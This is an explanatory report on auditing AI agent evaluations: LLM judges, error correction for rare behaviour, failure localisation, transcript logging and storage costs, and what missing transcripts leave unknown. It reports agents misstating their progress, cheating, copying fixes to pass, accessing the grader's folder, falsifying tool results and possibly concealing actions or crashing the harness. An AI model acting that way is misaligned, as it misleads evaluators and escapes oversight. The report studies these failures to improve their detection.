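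Two judges, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then read failed runs together with the policy and the answer key. The rubric required them to rule out that the agent had broken the policy or ignored the customer's request before attributing a failure to the task, for instance to an answer key that contradicted the policy. The researchers afterwards checked all 50 tasks by hand and found faults in 25. Nine had answers that conflicted with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. In one task, the tool for upgrading a cabin changed only the price.

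Kirgis and colleagues measured the effect on scores with pass^5, the estimated chance that an agent passes a task in all five runs, averaged over the tasks. This is a strict measure, since an agent with an 80 percent chance of passing each run would pass all five only 33 percent of the time. The average across the 13 models was 20.8 percent on all 50 tasks and 40.0 percent on the 25 sound ones, which implies an average of just 1.6 percent on the other 25, the faulty tasks.

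Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the benchmark understated the agents' ability by about half. This is right if the faulty tasks, once repaired, would be about as hard as the others. Otherwise, the score on a repaired benchmark could be anywhere from 20 percent, if agents still failed all 25 faulty tasks, to 70 percent, if they passed them all. The rubric covered only failed runs, so it could not reveal faults that let bad work pass.

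Kirgis and colleagues learned only after finishing their analysis that a team at Amazon had already checked the same tasks. The table compares that team and the two judges with Kirgis and colleagues' manual review.

| Reviewer | Tasks flagged | Also flagged in the manual review | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon team | 24 | 20 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 23 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 24 | 0.73 | 0.96 |

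Both judges found nearly all the faults but also flagged many sound tasks as faulty. An evaluator who relied on GPT-5 alone would have thrown out 12 good tasks and kept 15, two of them faulty. The labels were still useful for deciding which tasks to check by hand. The recall figures may be too high, because the researchers reviewed the tasks manually after the judges had produced a first set of labels.

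Some of the judges' apparent errors are matters of opinion. The two human teams agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks, and Sonnet 4.5 agreed with the manual review on 40. Sonnet 4.5 also flagged all 24 of the Amazon team's tasks, including four that Kirgis and colleagues considered sound, so the Amazon reviewers supported four of its nine "false" flags. Because careful human reviewers disagreed on almost a fifth of the tasks, a precision of 0.99 would not be meaningful for any judge.

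Labels from transcripts can also separate agents with similar scores. On 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pushed for something the policy forbade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in. An airline choosing between these two old models would have had a good reason to prefer Gemini.

### When the behaviour is rare

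A judge that seems accurate can be wrong about most of the transcripts it flags. Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain cheating, and a judge catches 95 percent of those and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest. It flags 95 transcripts with cheating and 198 without, so only 32 percent of its 293 flags are correct. Reporting the share of flagged transcripts as the cheating rate would give 2.9 percent, nearly three times the true rate of 1 percent.

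Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a standard correction from medical testing. In terms of a judge's flags, it is:

real rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

In the example, this gives (0.0293 − 0.02) / (0.95 − 0.02), which is 1 percent. But the evaluator has to estimate the false-positive rate from human labels, and when the behaviour is rare, small errors in that estimate change the result a lot. An estimate of 3 percent instead of 2 makes the result negative, which counts as zero, and an estimate of 1 percent makes it about 2 percent. Even if people labelled 400 clean transcripts, the uncertainty would be about 1.5 percentage points either way, which is more than the 1 percent rate being measured.

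Reading all 293 flagged transcripts is more practical. The evaluator would confirm 95 cases and could report that at least 0.95 percent of runs contained cheating. The five missed cases are harder to count, because a random sample of 500 from the 9,707 unflagged transcripts would probably contain none of them. Finding none in 500 would still be compatible with almost 60 missed cases. Dubois and colleagues suggest adding synthetic examples when real ones are scarce. These help to estimate recall if they resemble what agents really do.

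Comparisons between models are even easier to distort. Suppose a second model also cheats in 1 percent of its runs, but its writing style leads the judge to flag 4 percent of its clean transcripts. The judge would flag 4.9 percent of its runs. If the evaluator corrected that figure using the first model's false-positive rate, the result would be 3.1 percent, and the second model would appear to cheat three times as often as the first.

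Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this problem with judges that marked answers to exam-style questions. On the biology questions, a correction that used the same error rates for both models confidently identified the wrong model as more accurate. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model before deciding whether to use the same rates for all of them. For agents, this requires human-labeled runs from every model in the comparison, so using a judge saves less human work.

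### Finding where a run went wrong

To improve an agent, reviewers need to know where its failures began as well as how many there were. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) had people review the failed runs of GPT-5.5 on 165 web tasks, under four combinations of prompts and step limits. The reviewers first checked whether each failure was real. They trusted the recorded state of the website most, then screenshots, the results of individual actions and the final answer. They trusted the agent's own notes least and did not let them override the other evidence.

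This order mattered because seven of the 102 failed runs in the best-scoring set-up had notes describing the task as 100 percent complete. In another failed run, the agent entered the right dates for a sales report but never ran the report. Its notes recorded substantial progress, but the reviewers left the score at zero.

The reviewers overturned 47 failures across the four set-ups, often because the grader had rejected a correct answer over its format. These corrections raised the scores by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points. The review could not have lowered the scores, because nobody checked the runs that had passed. Gan and colleagues do not report how often their reviewers agreed, so it is hard to say how many of the 47 another team would also have overturned.

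For each remaining failure, the reviewers marked the first consequential error, which Gan and colleagues define as the earliest action, omission or unsupported belief that materially reduces the agent's chance of finishing within its remaining steps. Harmless exploration does not count. The reviewers also assigned each failure one main type. Of the 102 failures, 32 involved scrolling up and down without finding anything new. In 13, the agent ran out of steps while still exploring, and in another 13 it answered too early. These labels suggest specific repairs, such as a check that detects scrolling loops.

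The definition requires a reviewer to judge what the agent's chances would have been without the error, and the transcript doesn't contain that information. Shen, Tang and colleagues measured those chances in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), using a coding agent built on Qwen3.6-27B. They took 47 failed runs, restarted the agent many times from different points in each, and recorded how often it succeeded. A real turning point should appear as a drop in the success rate.

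Four LLM judges also marked the first mistake in each run. The agent's chance of success did not fall at 66 percent of the marked steps, though small drops may have gone unnoticed because the team often had only 16 restarts on each side of a step. Shen and colleagues estimate that restarting the agent at the marked steps would have lowered its overall success rate by 3 to 8 percentage points, partly because the judges also marked mistakes in runs that were going to succeed. The two newest judges did so in eight of ten successful runs.

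A human annotator flagged only one of those ten. But the team also tested ten human labels on failed runs, and five of them were at steps where the success rate did not fall. One annotator is too few to show how well people do in general, and all four judges came from OpenAI. The restarts also showed that in 30 of the 47 failures, the agent's chance of success declined over many steps, so there was no single mistake to find.

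People can still apply such labels consistently. In Zhao and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels and two people checked all 1,184 failed runs. Their agreement was between 0.78 and 0.94 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, though some of it may be because both had read the same draft. They placed the decisive error at step 7 in the median run, and the first visible sign of trouble typically came about ten steps later. In Shen and colleagues' restarts, the largest drop also came early, at a median of 28 percent of the way through. A reviewer who starts from the error message may therefore need to look well before it to find the decisive error.

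An error is also not enough to explain a failure. Zhao and colleagues found at least one in 71 percent of successful runs.

### Why a pattern is not a cause

Once the labels are reliable enough, Kirgis and colleagues advise counting how often a behaviour occurs in passed and failed runs before trying anything more complicated. If a supposed cause of failure appears more often in passed runs, either the rubric is wrong or something else is affecting the results. Statistical models can adjust for differences between tasks and agents, but they do not prove that a behaviour caused the outcome.

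Research on run length shows how drawing findings from transcripts can go wrong. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that failed runs by two coding agents were between 12.6 and 82.5 percent longer than successful ones, and suggested that stopping runs early could save computing power. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) examined 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Every agent's failed runs were again longer, by an average of 14 to 112 percent.

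The result reversed when runs were compared on the same task. On tasks that some agents solved and others did not, successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6. Successful runs were longer on 263 of 416 tasks. Pooling each agent's results across tasks can make long runs look like a cause of failure, because hard tasks take more steps and also produce more failures.

The comparison within tasks also has a weakness, because it compares different agents. Better agents may take more steps and succeed more often without the extra steps causing the success. An evaluator can't learn from either result whether a given agent would do better with a tighter limit. That would require running the same agent on the same tasks under different limits. A rule that stopped every long run could cut off an agent that was about to solve a hard task.

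### Are judges worth their cost?

Critics object that evaluators read transcripts because they don't trust automatic scores, but an LLM judge just gives them another automatic score with a more complicated rubric. Someone then has to evaluate the judge, and perhaps whatever evaluates the judge. Kirgis and colleagues reply that reading for a specific behaviour is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps, so a model that is an unreliable agent can still be a competent judge.

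The evidence supports using model judges for narrow questions, such as whether the agent read a certain file. The case for them is much weaker when they have to follow a whole run or explain a failure, as the tests by Shen and colleagues show. In Advani's study, judges also did poorly at noticing that a confident closing message was false. Another model's output can't settle whether the labels are right, so someone has to check them against a database, a rerun, a careful human reading or some other evidence. When people disagree too, as they did over tau-bench, the evaluator can report how much the result changes under each set of labels.

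Reading a transcript takes fewer tokens than running the agent, because the agent's model usually processes the conversation again at every step. If each of 200 steps adds 1,000 tokens, the model processes about 20 million tokens over the run, while a judge that reads the finished transcript once processes 200,000, 1 percent as many. The difference in cost is smaller, because providers often charge less for text that a model has just processed.

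The cost still adds up when evaluators use several judges and keep revising the rubric. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, running three judges once over the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's 2.5 billion tokens of logs would cost $7,500. Five rounds of revision on the full set would cost $37,500, almost as much as the runs. Dubois and colleagues therefore advise developing the rubric on a small, varied subset. A cheap first filter, like the one in Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts, saves more, but the cases it misses never reach the judge. If the filter catches 90 percent of real cases and the judge catches 95 percent of those, the search finds about 86 percent of all real cases.

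Human time is often the tighter limit. At ten minutes each, the 293 flagged transcripts in the example above would take almost 49 hours to read. Testing causes also requires many restarts. Shen and colleagues needed an average of 331 for each failed run.

Kirgis and colleagues think an evaluator with a fixed budget gains more from reading a few transcripts closely than from adding runs or tasks. Their own case supports this, because more runs on tau-bench would only have measured the agents more precisely on 25 faulty tasks. If someone has already checked the tasks and the grader, and the only doubt is whether a 2-point gap between two agents is due to chance, more runs are the better use of the budget.

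## What it costs to record and store transcripts

Reviewers can only read what the harness saved, and evaluators sometimes save less to keep log files small. Leaving out text saves almost no money. A harness that records every request in full can produce files hundreds of times larger than necessary, but storing each message once avoids most of the excess. Screenshots, copies of the test environment and staff time cost much more.

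### Why full logs grow so quickly

The scaffold sends the conversation to the model again at every step, so a harness that saves each request in full stores the same messages repeatedly. It saves the task instruction at every step, the first reply at every step after the first, and later messages fewer times.

Suppose a run has N steps and each adds s tokens. The first request contains s tokens, the second 2s and the last N × s, so the saved requests contain:

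s × (1 + 2 + … + N) = s × N × (N + 1) / 2

If each request repeats the whole conversation so far, saving every request in full for a run of 500 steps at 2,000 tokens each means storing 250.5 million tokens, or about 1 GB at 4 bytes per token. Saving each message once takes only 1 million tokens, or about 4 MB. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the space needed for the requests but only doubles the space needed for the messages.

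Saving each message once loses nothing if the harness also records which messages went into each request. If every step adds two messages, the 500 requests contain 250,500 messages in total, counting repeats. Listing them at 4 bytes per reference takes 1 MB, so the whole record is about 5 MB.

The list matters because scaffolds don't always send the whole conversation. When the context window is nearly full, many compact the conversation by summarising or dropping older messages. According to UK AISI, compaction in Inspect affects only what the model sees, and the agent keeps the full history. A reviewer with the history but not the list might think an agent was ignoring a rule at step 400, when compaction had removed that rule from the model's input at step 300. Compaction also slows the growth in the total size of the requests. If the scaffold in the example never sent more than 200,000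 tokens at once, the requests would add up to 90 million tokens at most.

Running costs grow in a similar way because providers charge for the repeated text. *Expensively Quadratic*, from exe.dev, charts this growth for an ordinary coding conversation. In *Agent’s own prior output is the #1 uncached cost driver at 35.2%*, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity reports a session of 2,422 steps that used about 320 million input tokens, or roughly 132,000 per step. Larridin, a software company, cites a 2026 study in which Bai and colleagues measured about 154 input tokens for every output token on agentic coding tasks.

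### How Inspect keeps its logs small

*Log Files*, UK AISI's guide to logging in Inspect, describes several ways to save space. The default format is a binary file, typically an eighth the size of the same log in JSON, a common text format. Inspect stores each image or other large block once, as an attachment, and puts a reference wherever it occurs. Version 0.3.206, dated 15 April in UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026), also stores repeated messages once and uses a newer compression method.

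The changes in that version made logs about ten times smaller on typical agent benchmarks such as SWE-bench and Cybench, and UK AISI reports much greater savings on longer tasks. The tenfold saving is smaller than the roughly 200-fold saving in the example above because most benchmark runs are shorter and Inspect already stored large blocks only once. The tenfold figure compares old logs with new ones, while the figure of an eighth compares two file types, so multiplying them may not give the combined saving. A similar change to vitals, an evaluation package for the programming language R, made its logs roughly four times smaller for long, tool-heavy evaluations, according to release notes from tidyverse, the project behind it.

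Smaller files mainly help the people who open them. Some Inspect logs are several gigabytes, and JSON logs can load slowly once they pass 50 MB. With the binary format, a reviewer can open a single run, or just the scores, without loading the rest.

Storing content by reference also makes a log easier to misread. A script that reads Inspect's event list without fetching the attachments gets a reference instead of the text. Saved messages also have to stay as the model saw them, but until a fix in October 2026, the logged inputs and outputs of a model call could change if the agent later edited a message in place. Older logs of agents that rewrite their own history may not show the original text.

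Inspect saves only the first few raw requests and responses for each model (five since April 2026), plus any that failed. The conversation in the log is Inspect's own version of the exchange, whereas the raw request is exactly what the harness sent to the provider. A few examples are enough to check that the two match. Evaluators can save every raw call by changing one setting, but UK AISI says Inspect doesn't do so by default because of the storage cost.

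Inspect keeps the provider's identifiers for each request and response, and since October 2026 has done so even for calls whose raw text it discards. The exception is that it doesn't save request identifiers when it sends requests in batches. An identifier takes up very little space and lets an evaluator ask the provider about a single request, which could help when a model's behaviour changes for no clear reason. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replaced the model behind an address without notice, and that services such as OpenRouter, which pass requests on to other providers, could serve versions of a model with different numerical precision under the same name. The identifier is useful only if the provider still has its own record and agrees to share it.

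Some of the most valuable entries take up very little space. Since 24 April 2026, Inspect has recorded a tool event when an approver rejects a call, so the attempt is visible in the transcript. In the invented example of the agent that tried to open the grader's folder, such an entry might take a few hundred bytes.

### Storage next to the cost of the runs

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's 2.5 billion tokens of logs take up about 10 GB as plain text. The runs that produced them cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each on average. Hugging Face's *Storage limits* lists a price of $18 per terabyte a month for private data, so storing 10 GB would cost 18 cents a month, though it would also fit in a free account. Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing* gives almost the same price, about 2 cents per gigabyte a month for standard storage in a single region. Ten years of storage at Hugging Face's price would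 cost about $22, or 0.05 percent of the cost of the runs.

The next table applies the $18 price to 10,000 runs like the 500-step example. The sizes of the screenshots and snapshots are assumptions.

| What the evaluator saves for 10,000 runs | Total size | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| Each message once, with references | 50 GB | $0.90 |
| Every request in full | 10 TB | $180 |
| A 500 KB screenshot at every step | 2.5 TB | $45 |
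| A 2 GB snapshot of the environment at the end of each run | 20 TB | $360 |
| A 2 GB snapshot after every step | 10,000 TB | $180,000 |

Storing even the 10 TB of full requests would cost little compared with the runs. In September 2025, Kapoor and colleagues recorded a price of 10 cents per million input tokens for Gemini 2.0 Flash, a cheap model. At that price, without a discount for repeated text, the input for one 500-step run would cost $25. Storing its 5 MB record for a year would cost about a tenth of a cent.

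Storage can become a noticeable expense for an AI company that also keeps transcripts of its training runs. If each of the 481 million transcripts in Anthropic's search took up 1 MB, they would fill 481 TB. Storing them would cost about $6,700 a month at Hugging Face's discounted rate for that volume.

### Larger costs

An evaluator may want some snapshots of the test environment because experiments like those of Shen and colleagues, which restart an agent partway through a run, need the environment as it was at that point or a way to rebuild it. Saving a full copy of the test machine's disk after every step is too expensive, but most of the disk does not change from one step to the next. The storage service that Hugging Face (2026) launched in March splits files into chunks and skips those it already holds. If 1 percent of a 2 GB disk changed at each step, 500 snapshots would need about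 12 GB instead of 1,000 GB.

Recording runs from many models also takes engineering work. Kapoor and colleagues had to deal with providers that use incompatible interfaces and count tokens differently, and they found critical bugs in Weave, their logging tool. Setting up one benchmark, which involves far more than logging, could take a person-week before they built a shared harness that cut the time to hours. At one week each and an assumed $4,000 per week, nine benchmarks would have cost $36,000 to set up without the harness, nearly as much as all the runs.

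A crash can destroy a record before the harness writes it to the log file. Inspect writes a log even when an evaluation fails or someone interrupts it, but it may hold finished runs before adding them to the file. When an evaluator has more runs going at once, Inspect writes to the file less often, so a crash can erase more. Since April 2026, a recovery command has been able to restore finished and partial runs from a temporary database, if the database survived the crash.

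Frequent saving could also make the amount of data uploaded grow with the square of the number of runs. Until late October 2026, Inspect could upload the whole log file again each time it saved new runs to Amazon's S3 storage service. If 100 runs of 10 MB each finished one at a time, storing the 1 GB log this way would mean uploading 50.5 GB. Inspect now uploads only the new runs.

Rerunning a lost task on the leaderboard would have cost a couple of dollars on average, but a new run cannot replace the lost one as evidence, because an agent that did something unusual the first time may not do it again.

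Transcripts also need protection, because a record of a cybersecurity test may contain working attack code, passwords or personal data. Dubois and colleagues list removing sensitive and personal information as a step in preparing logs for analysis. This requires judgment, because a password in a transcript may be the evidence that the agent found one. It is safer to remove such details from a working copy and keep the original under stricter access controls.

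A log file can be a security risk. Retrying an evaluation from an Inspect log runs code that the log specifies, so UK AISI advises users to retry only logs they trust. In October 2026, UK AISI stopped Inspect from loading such code by default when a user edits or recovers a log.

Reading takes the most time. At ten minutes each, reading 1 percent of the leaderboard's 21,730 transcripts would take 36 hours. At an assumed $60 per hour, that would cost about $2,200, enough to store all 21,730 for a thousand years at today's price. LLM judges can add thousands of dollars more.

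### What each saving makes impossible to find out

| Way of saving space | Question that nobody can answer later |
|---|---|
| Save only failed runs | Did the agent pass by a shortcut? |
| Save a random sample of runs | What happened in a particular run outside the sample? Did something rare ever happen? |
| Cut long tool results in the record | Did the agent see the leaked answer, warning or error message? |
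| Drop images | Did the agent misread the page, or did the page mislead it? |
| Delete everything after a fixed period | Did older agents also do what reviewers have only now learned to look for? |

Saving only failed runs discards useful evidence, even though evaluators often open transcripts to find out what went wrong. It would have removed every case in which Opus 4.8 copied a fix and passed. Reviewers also need passing runs for comparison. With failed runs alone, Zhao and colleagues could not have discovered that most successful runs also contained errors, and they might have blamed errors for more failures than they caused.

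A random sample works well for estimating how often a common behaviour occurs. If 20 percent of runs contain refusals, 1,000 transcripts are enough to estimate that rate to within about 2.5 percentage points. Random sampling is nearly useless for finding rare incidents. Anthropic's first review found unauthorised access in six of 141,006 runs. A random 1 percent sample of those transcripts would have had a 6 percent chance of including any of the six, and a 10 percent sample would have had a 47 percent chance.

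The effect of shortening tool results depends on when the harness does it. Inspect can shorten a long result before the model receives it, in which case the agent received only the shortened text. If the harness shortens only the saved copy, a reviewer can no longer tell what the agent received. A limit on the saved length of error messages could easily have removed the revealing file path in the AgentHarm case.

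Images matter most for agents that use websites or phones, as in Gan and colleagues' review. Inspect keeps images by default, but users can turn this off. An evaluator short of space could store smaller copies, or keep the images from all flagged runs and a random sample of the others. Either would preserve more evidence than dropping every image, although some text may be unreadable in smaller copies.

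Messages, tool calls, settings and scores are cheap enough to store for every run. Screenshots and snapshots take up far more space, so it makes sense to thin these out first, after reviewers have searched the runs for known problems. A later search may still flag a run whose images no longer exist.

### How long to keep transcripts

Evaluators who delete transcripts on a fixed date can't use them to answer questions that come up later. Anthropic did not find its fourth incident, from January 2026, until August at the earliest. If it had deleted transcripts after six months, the evidence would have been gone by then. Evaluators also develop better judges over time, but they can apply them to old runs only if they still have the transcripts.

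Text is cheap enough to store that evaluators have little reason to delete it, and transcripts they rarely read can go into cheaper storage. Google Cloud charges about 0.12 cents per gigabyte a month for its archive class, roughly a seventeenth of the standard price. Google bills for at least 365 days of archive storage and charges 5 cents per gigabyte to read the data. For 1 TB, the archive saves about $17 a month, and reading everything once costs $47, so the archive is cheaper if evaluators search the whole collection less than about once every three months. Network charges may also apply if the data leaves Google's systems.

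Privacy and security are better reasons to delete transcripts. A transcript with real passwords or personal data could leak for as long as it stays on a server, and some laws limit how long an organisation may keep such data. An evaluator who removes those details may be able to keep the rest indefinitely. If evaluators have to delete whole transcripts, they can at least keep a note of which runs existed, when they were deleted and what earlier searches had covered, so that later readers don't take the missing transcripts as evidence that nothing went wrong.

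### Common log formats

Old transcripts are useful only if current software can read them, and evaluators' results are easier to compare if their logs have the same structure. No single standard covers all agent evaluations, but several projects have made Inspect's format usable outside Inspect. One command prints the format's formal description, and another converts a log of either file type to plain JSON, so programs in other languages can read it. The vitals package writes its logs for Inspect's viewer. Inspect can also run agents built on other scaffolds, including Claude Code and Codex CLI, and record them in its own format.

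The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's harness requires each scaffold to provide one simple function and uses Weave to record model calls from any provider. This makes it easy to add agents, but a tool that records model calls may miss what happens between them, such as a command that a safeguard blocked.

Two logs in the same format don't necessarily contain the same information. Earlier versions of vitals dropped or approximated some details, including the model's reasoning and the reason it stopped, even though the format supported them. Similarly, until 21 October 2026, Inspect did not record some tool calls from outside scaffolds as tool events. A reviewer comparing the number of tool calls across agents could have mistaken the missing events for a difference in behaviour.

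Log formats also change. Only versions 0.4.22 and later of Inspect Scout, UK AISI's tool for analysing transcripts, can read logs in which Inspect stores repeated messages once. Inspect can convert old logs to the new format, and UK AISI recommends reading logs through its software instead of parsing the files directly, because the format varies. For transcripts that may be needed for years, an evaluator can also save a plain JSON copy and the version number of the software that wrote them. If the text compresses well, the extra copy will cost little to store.

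## What can still be claimed when transcripts are missing or incomplete

Even careful evaluators end up with missing or incomplete transcripts, because harnesses crash and providers withhold reasoning. These gaps weaken a claim that something never happened much more than a claim that it did. One transcript of an agent opening the grader's folder shows that it did so in that run, no matter how many other transcripts are missing. To claim that no agent opened the folder, an evaluator needs a record of every run or a good reason to think the missing runs were like the saved ones.

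| What is missing | Claims that survive | Claims that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except the score, submission or final state | How often the grader accepted a result; what the agent submitted or left behind | That the agent tried, refused, was blocked or avoided shortcuts |
| The transcripts of some runs | Anything found in the saved ones, as a minimum count | That no run contained the behaviour |
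| Part of a tool result | That the agent made the call | That the agent saw, or did not see, a particular line |
| The end of a transcript | What happened before the cut | How the run ended; that the agent never did something |
| The reasoning trace | Tool calls, messages and the submission | That the agent never considered an action |
| Actions outside the recorded channel | What the agent did with the recorded tools | That it did nothing else |

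### When only the score or final state survives

A score is enough to show how often an agent passed but not how it failed, and two agents with the same score may have failed in opposite ways. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested five models, each with two scaffolds, on 656 simulated tasks such as refunding a duplicate charge. On the tasks that required a single action, GLM-5.2 passed 32.1 percent of runs with one scaffold and 31.3 percent with the other, but it failed differently with each. With the first, it acted before checking the necessary facts in 66 percent of runs and failed to act in 1 percent. With the second, it acted too early in 29 percent and failed to act in 37 percent.

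The final state can be just as ambiguous. In some of the tasks, the agent was supposed to investigate and then change nothing. An agent that gives up immediately leaves the same final state as one that checks every record and decides not to act, so a grader that checks only the final state would pass both. Across the ten combinations of model and scaffold, agents took no action but also failed to finish the investigation in 21.7 to 62.9 percent of runs of these tasks.

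A final state also can't show how often an agent tried something forbidden and failed. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, separates the two parts of the problem with a simple formula:

e = a × b

The chance that an out-of-scope action takes effect at a given step is e = a × b, where a is the chance that the agent attempts one and b is the chance that the environment lets the attempt succeed. The same formula works for whole runs if the agent makes at most one such attempt per run. Suppose the final states show out-of-scope effects in 1 percent of runs. The agent might have made attempts in 1 percent of runs with nothing to stop it, or in 20 percent of runs against defences that stopped 19 attempts out of 20. An evaluator who knows how often the defences fail can divide e by b to find a. If the defences never fail, e is zero whatever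 the agent does, and the final states contain no information about its attempts.

Many evaluators don't publish the outcomes that would distinguish these cases. Bouke audited 102 agent-safety evaluations published between January 2025 and September 2026. The evaluators counted running out of budget as an ordinary failure in 79 of them and treated a safe stop as a separate outcome in only 26. None of the evaluations reported everything needed to estimate how the chances of finishing, stopping and going out of scope change over a run.

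An evaluator who can't keep full transcripts can still support some of these claims by saving a few facts about each run, such as the stop reason and the numbers of tool calls and blocked calls. According to UK AISI, for example, Inspect counts refusals as an evaluation runs and can log each one as a warning. A count of blocked calls would show that an agent attempted something the safeguards did not allow, but a reviewer would need the calls themselves to judge how serious the attempts were.

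### What 200 lost transcripts could hide

Suppose an evaluator completes 500 runs, saves 300 transcripts, and finds no forbidden attempt in any of them. If the harness lost the other 200 at random and the reviewers missed nothing, the 300 are a fair sample. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the rate p at which 300 clean transcripts in a row would occur only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/300 = 1%

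This bound applies to the agent's underlying rate of attempts, and therefore to what to expect from more runs in the same set-up. The bound for the 500 runs themselves is a little tighter. If four of them had contained an attempt, there would be a 2.5 percent chance that all four were among the 200 whose transcripts were lost, so the evaluator can be 95 percent confident that there were no more than three.

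If the loss was not random, all 200 runs with missing transcripts, or 40 percent of the 500, could have contained a forbidden attempt. Reading the 300 saved transcripts more carefully can't lower that figure. To lower it, the evaluator needs evidence about the other 200 runs or about why their transcripts are missing.

The two bounds are far apart, so it helps to calculate what lies between them. If lost runs were k times as likely as saved ones to contain an attempt, and the rate among saved runs was at its upper bound of 1 percent, the overall rate would be:

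0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × k × 1%

With k = 10, this is 4.6 percent. An evaluator who wants to claim a rate below 2 percent has to argue that k is less than 3.5.

The 1 percent figure also assumes that review catches every real case. If a monitor catches only 87 percent of them, as METR's best one did for one kind of cheating, the bound rises to about 1.15 percent. Repeated runs of the same task can raise it much more. If the 300 transcripts come from 30 tasks with ten runs each, and the agent makes a forbidden attempt either in every run of a task or in none, the evaluator has only 30 independent observations, and the bound is 9.5 percent even with perfect review.

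Missing transcripts affect a positive finding much less. If reviewers had confirmed forbidden attempts in six of the 300 saved runs, then at least six of all 500 runs, or 1.2 percent, would have contained one, no matter why the other transcripts were lost.

### Why harnesses rarely lose runs at random

Long runs are more likely to be lost. If a server can fail at any moment and a failure erases every unfinished run, a ten-hour run is about ten times as likely to be lost as a one-hour run. Long runs also produce larger files and are more likely to hit time and memory limits.

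Longer runs also give the agent more chances to do something forbidden. Suppose every step carries the same 1 in 30,000 chance of a forbidden attempt, and the harness saves 300 runs of 100 steps each but loses 200 runs of 3,000 steps each. The saved runs would contain about one attempt on average, and 37 percent of the time they would contain none. About 19 of the lost runs, or 9.5 percent, would contain an attempt. The true rate across all runs would be about 4 percent, four times the upper bound an evaluator would calculate after finding no attempts in the saved runs.

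Crashes are a further problem because the agent can cause them. An agent that fills the disk, kills the wrong process or attacks the harness may destroy the record of what it was doing. An agent may also hide its actions deliberately. Bouke treats concealment as a form of missing data that makes both attempts and successful out-of-scope actions look rarer than they are. This is a practical concern because agents had falsified tool results in some transcripts in the OpenAI incident described above.

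Planned cut-offs are much less harmful. If an evaluator stops every run at 500 steps, the results fairly measure what the agent does in its first 500 steps. Bouke's method for estimating risk over a run requires such a limit, fixed in advance and not triggered by anything in the run. A limit that depends on the run, such as stopping when the server runs out of memory, may remove exactly the runs that went wrong. Results from a fixed limit may still not apply to a longer one, because an agent that knows the limit may behave differently near it.

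The 40 percent bound is arguably alarmist, since hardly anyone would believe that all 200 lost runs contained a forbidden attempt when all 300 saved ones were clean. But an evaluator who reports only the 1 percent bound is assuming that the transcripts were lost at random. That assumption can be checked against scores, run times and token counts, which are often still available when the transcript is not. Random loss is more plausible if the lost runs covered the same tasks as the saved ones, took about as long and passed about as often. If the missing transcripts were all on a single failed disk and the harness had assigned runs to disks at random, the 1 percent bound is easy to defend.

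### Publishing coverage

Readers can only judge the effect of missing runs if the evaluator says how many there were. Lin and colleagues define coverage as the number of scored runs divided by the number of planned runs, and report it separately from the score. In the example of 500 runs, score coverage could be 100 percent while transcript coverage was 60 percent. An evaluator making claims about both results and behaviour should publish both coverage figures.

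Lin and colleagues also prohibit counting an unscored run as a refusal or as successful restraint. This matters most when the agent is supposed to do nothing, because a run that crashes before the first tool call leaves the same final state as one in which the agent correctly held back. Suppose that in 100 runs of such a task, the agent held back in 60, acted in 20 and crashed in 20. It held back in 75 percent of the runs that finished. Counting the crashes as restraint would present 80 percent, the highest figure the evidence allows, as a measured result.

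Their rule separates infrastructure faults from agent faults. An agent that makes an invalid tool call or wastes its allotted time still fails, while a run cut short by the infrastructure only lowers coverage. This is fair as long as the record shows why the run ended. If an agent's own command used up the machine's memory, the harness might record an infrastructure fault, and the evaluator would exclude a run that should have counted as a failure.

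An overall coverage figure can hide gaps concentrated in a few conditions, as it did in one of Lin and colleagues' experiments. They compared how well agents judged a proposed action when given the evidence with how well the agents did when they had to find it themselves. The experiment had 1,980 planned runs across ten combinations of model and scaffold, and infrastructure failures left 194 of them unscored. Overall coverage was 90.2 percent, but all the unscored runs came from four combinations, where coverage was only about three quarters.

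The comparison needed six runs for each underlying task, three in each condition. Each of the two combinations that used the model Qwen3.8 had all six runs for only one of the 33 tasks. Lin and colleagues published the coverage for Qwen3.8 but omitted its accuracy estimates. For DeepSeek-V4, they reported results from 87 and 81 of the 99 scenarios, and warned readers not to rank the incomplete combinations against the others. Their main results had no missing runs, so the gaps did not affect those conclusions.

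This is a sensible way to handle missing data because it withdraws only the results that the surviving runs can't support. A score for Qwen3.8 based on the one complete task would have had no practical meaning, and leaving the model out without explanation would have hidden that the experiment had failed for one model in five.

### Shortened tool results and transcripts that end early

If the harness saved only part of a tool result, a reviewer may be able to recover the rest by running the tool again. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) tested agents that answered questions by running a simulation program. For 5,773 runs with complete logs, the researchers rebuilt each input file as it was at the time and ran the program again, 11,007 times in all. They compared the new output with the saved report in 5,009 cases. The two were identical in 4,971 cases, and in the other 38 they differed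 only in the order of the lines.

This worked because the program gives the same output for the same input, and the researchers had the original inputs, program and database. It would not work for a search engine or a live website, whose content may have changed since the run. It would also fail if the agent had altered a file and the harness had not saved the change.

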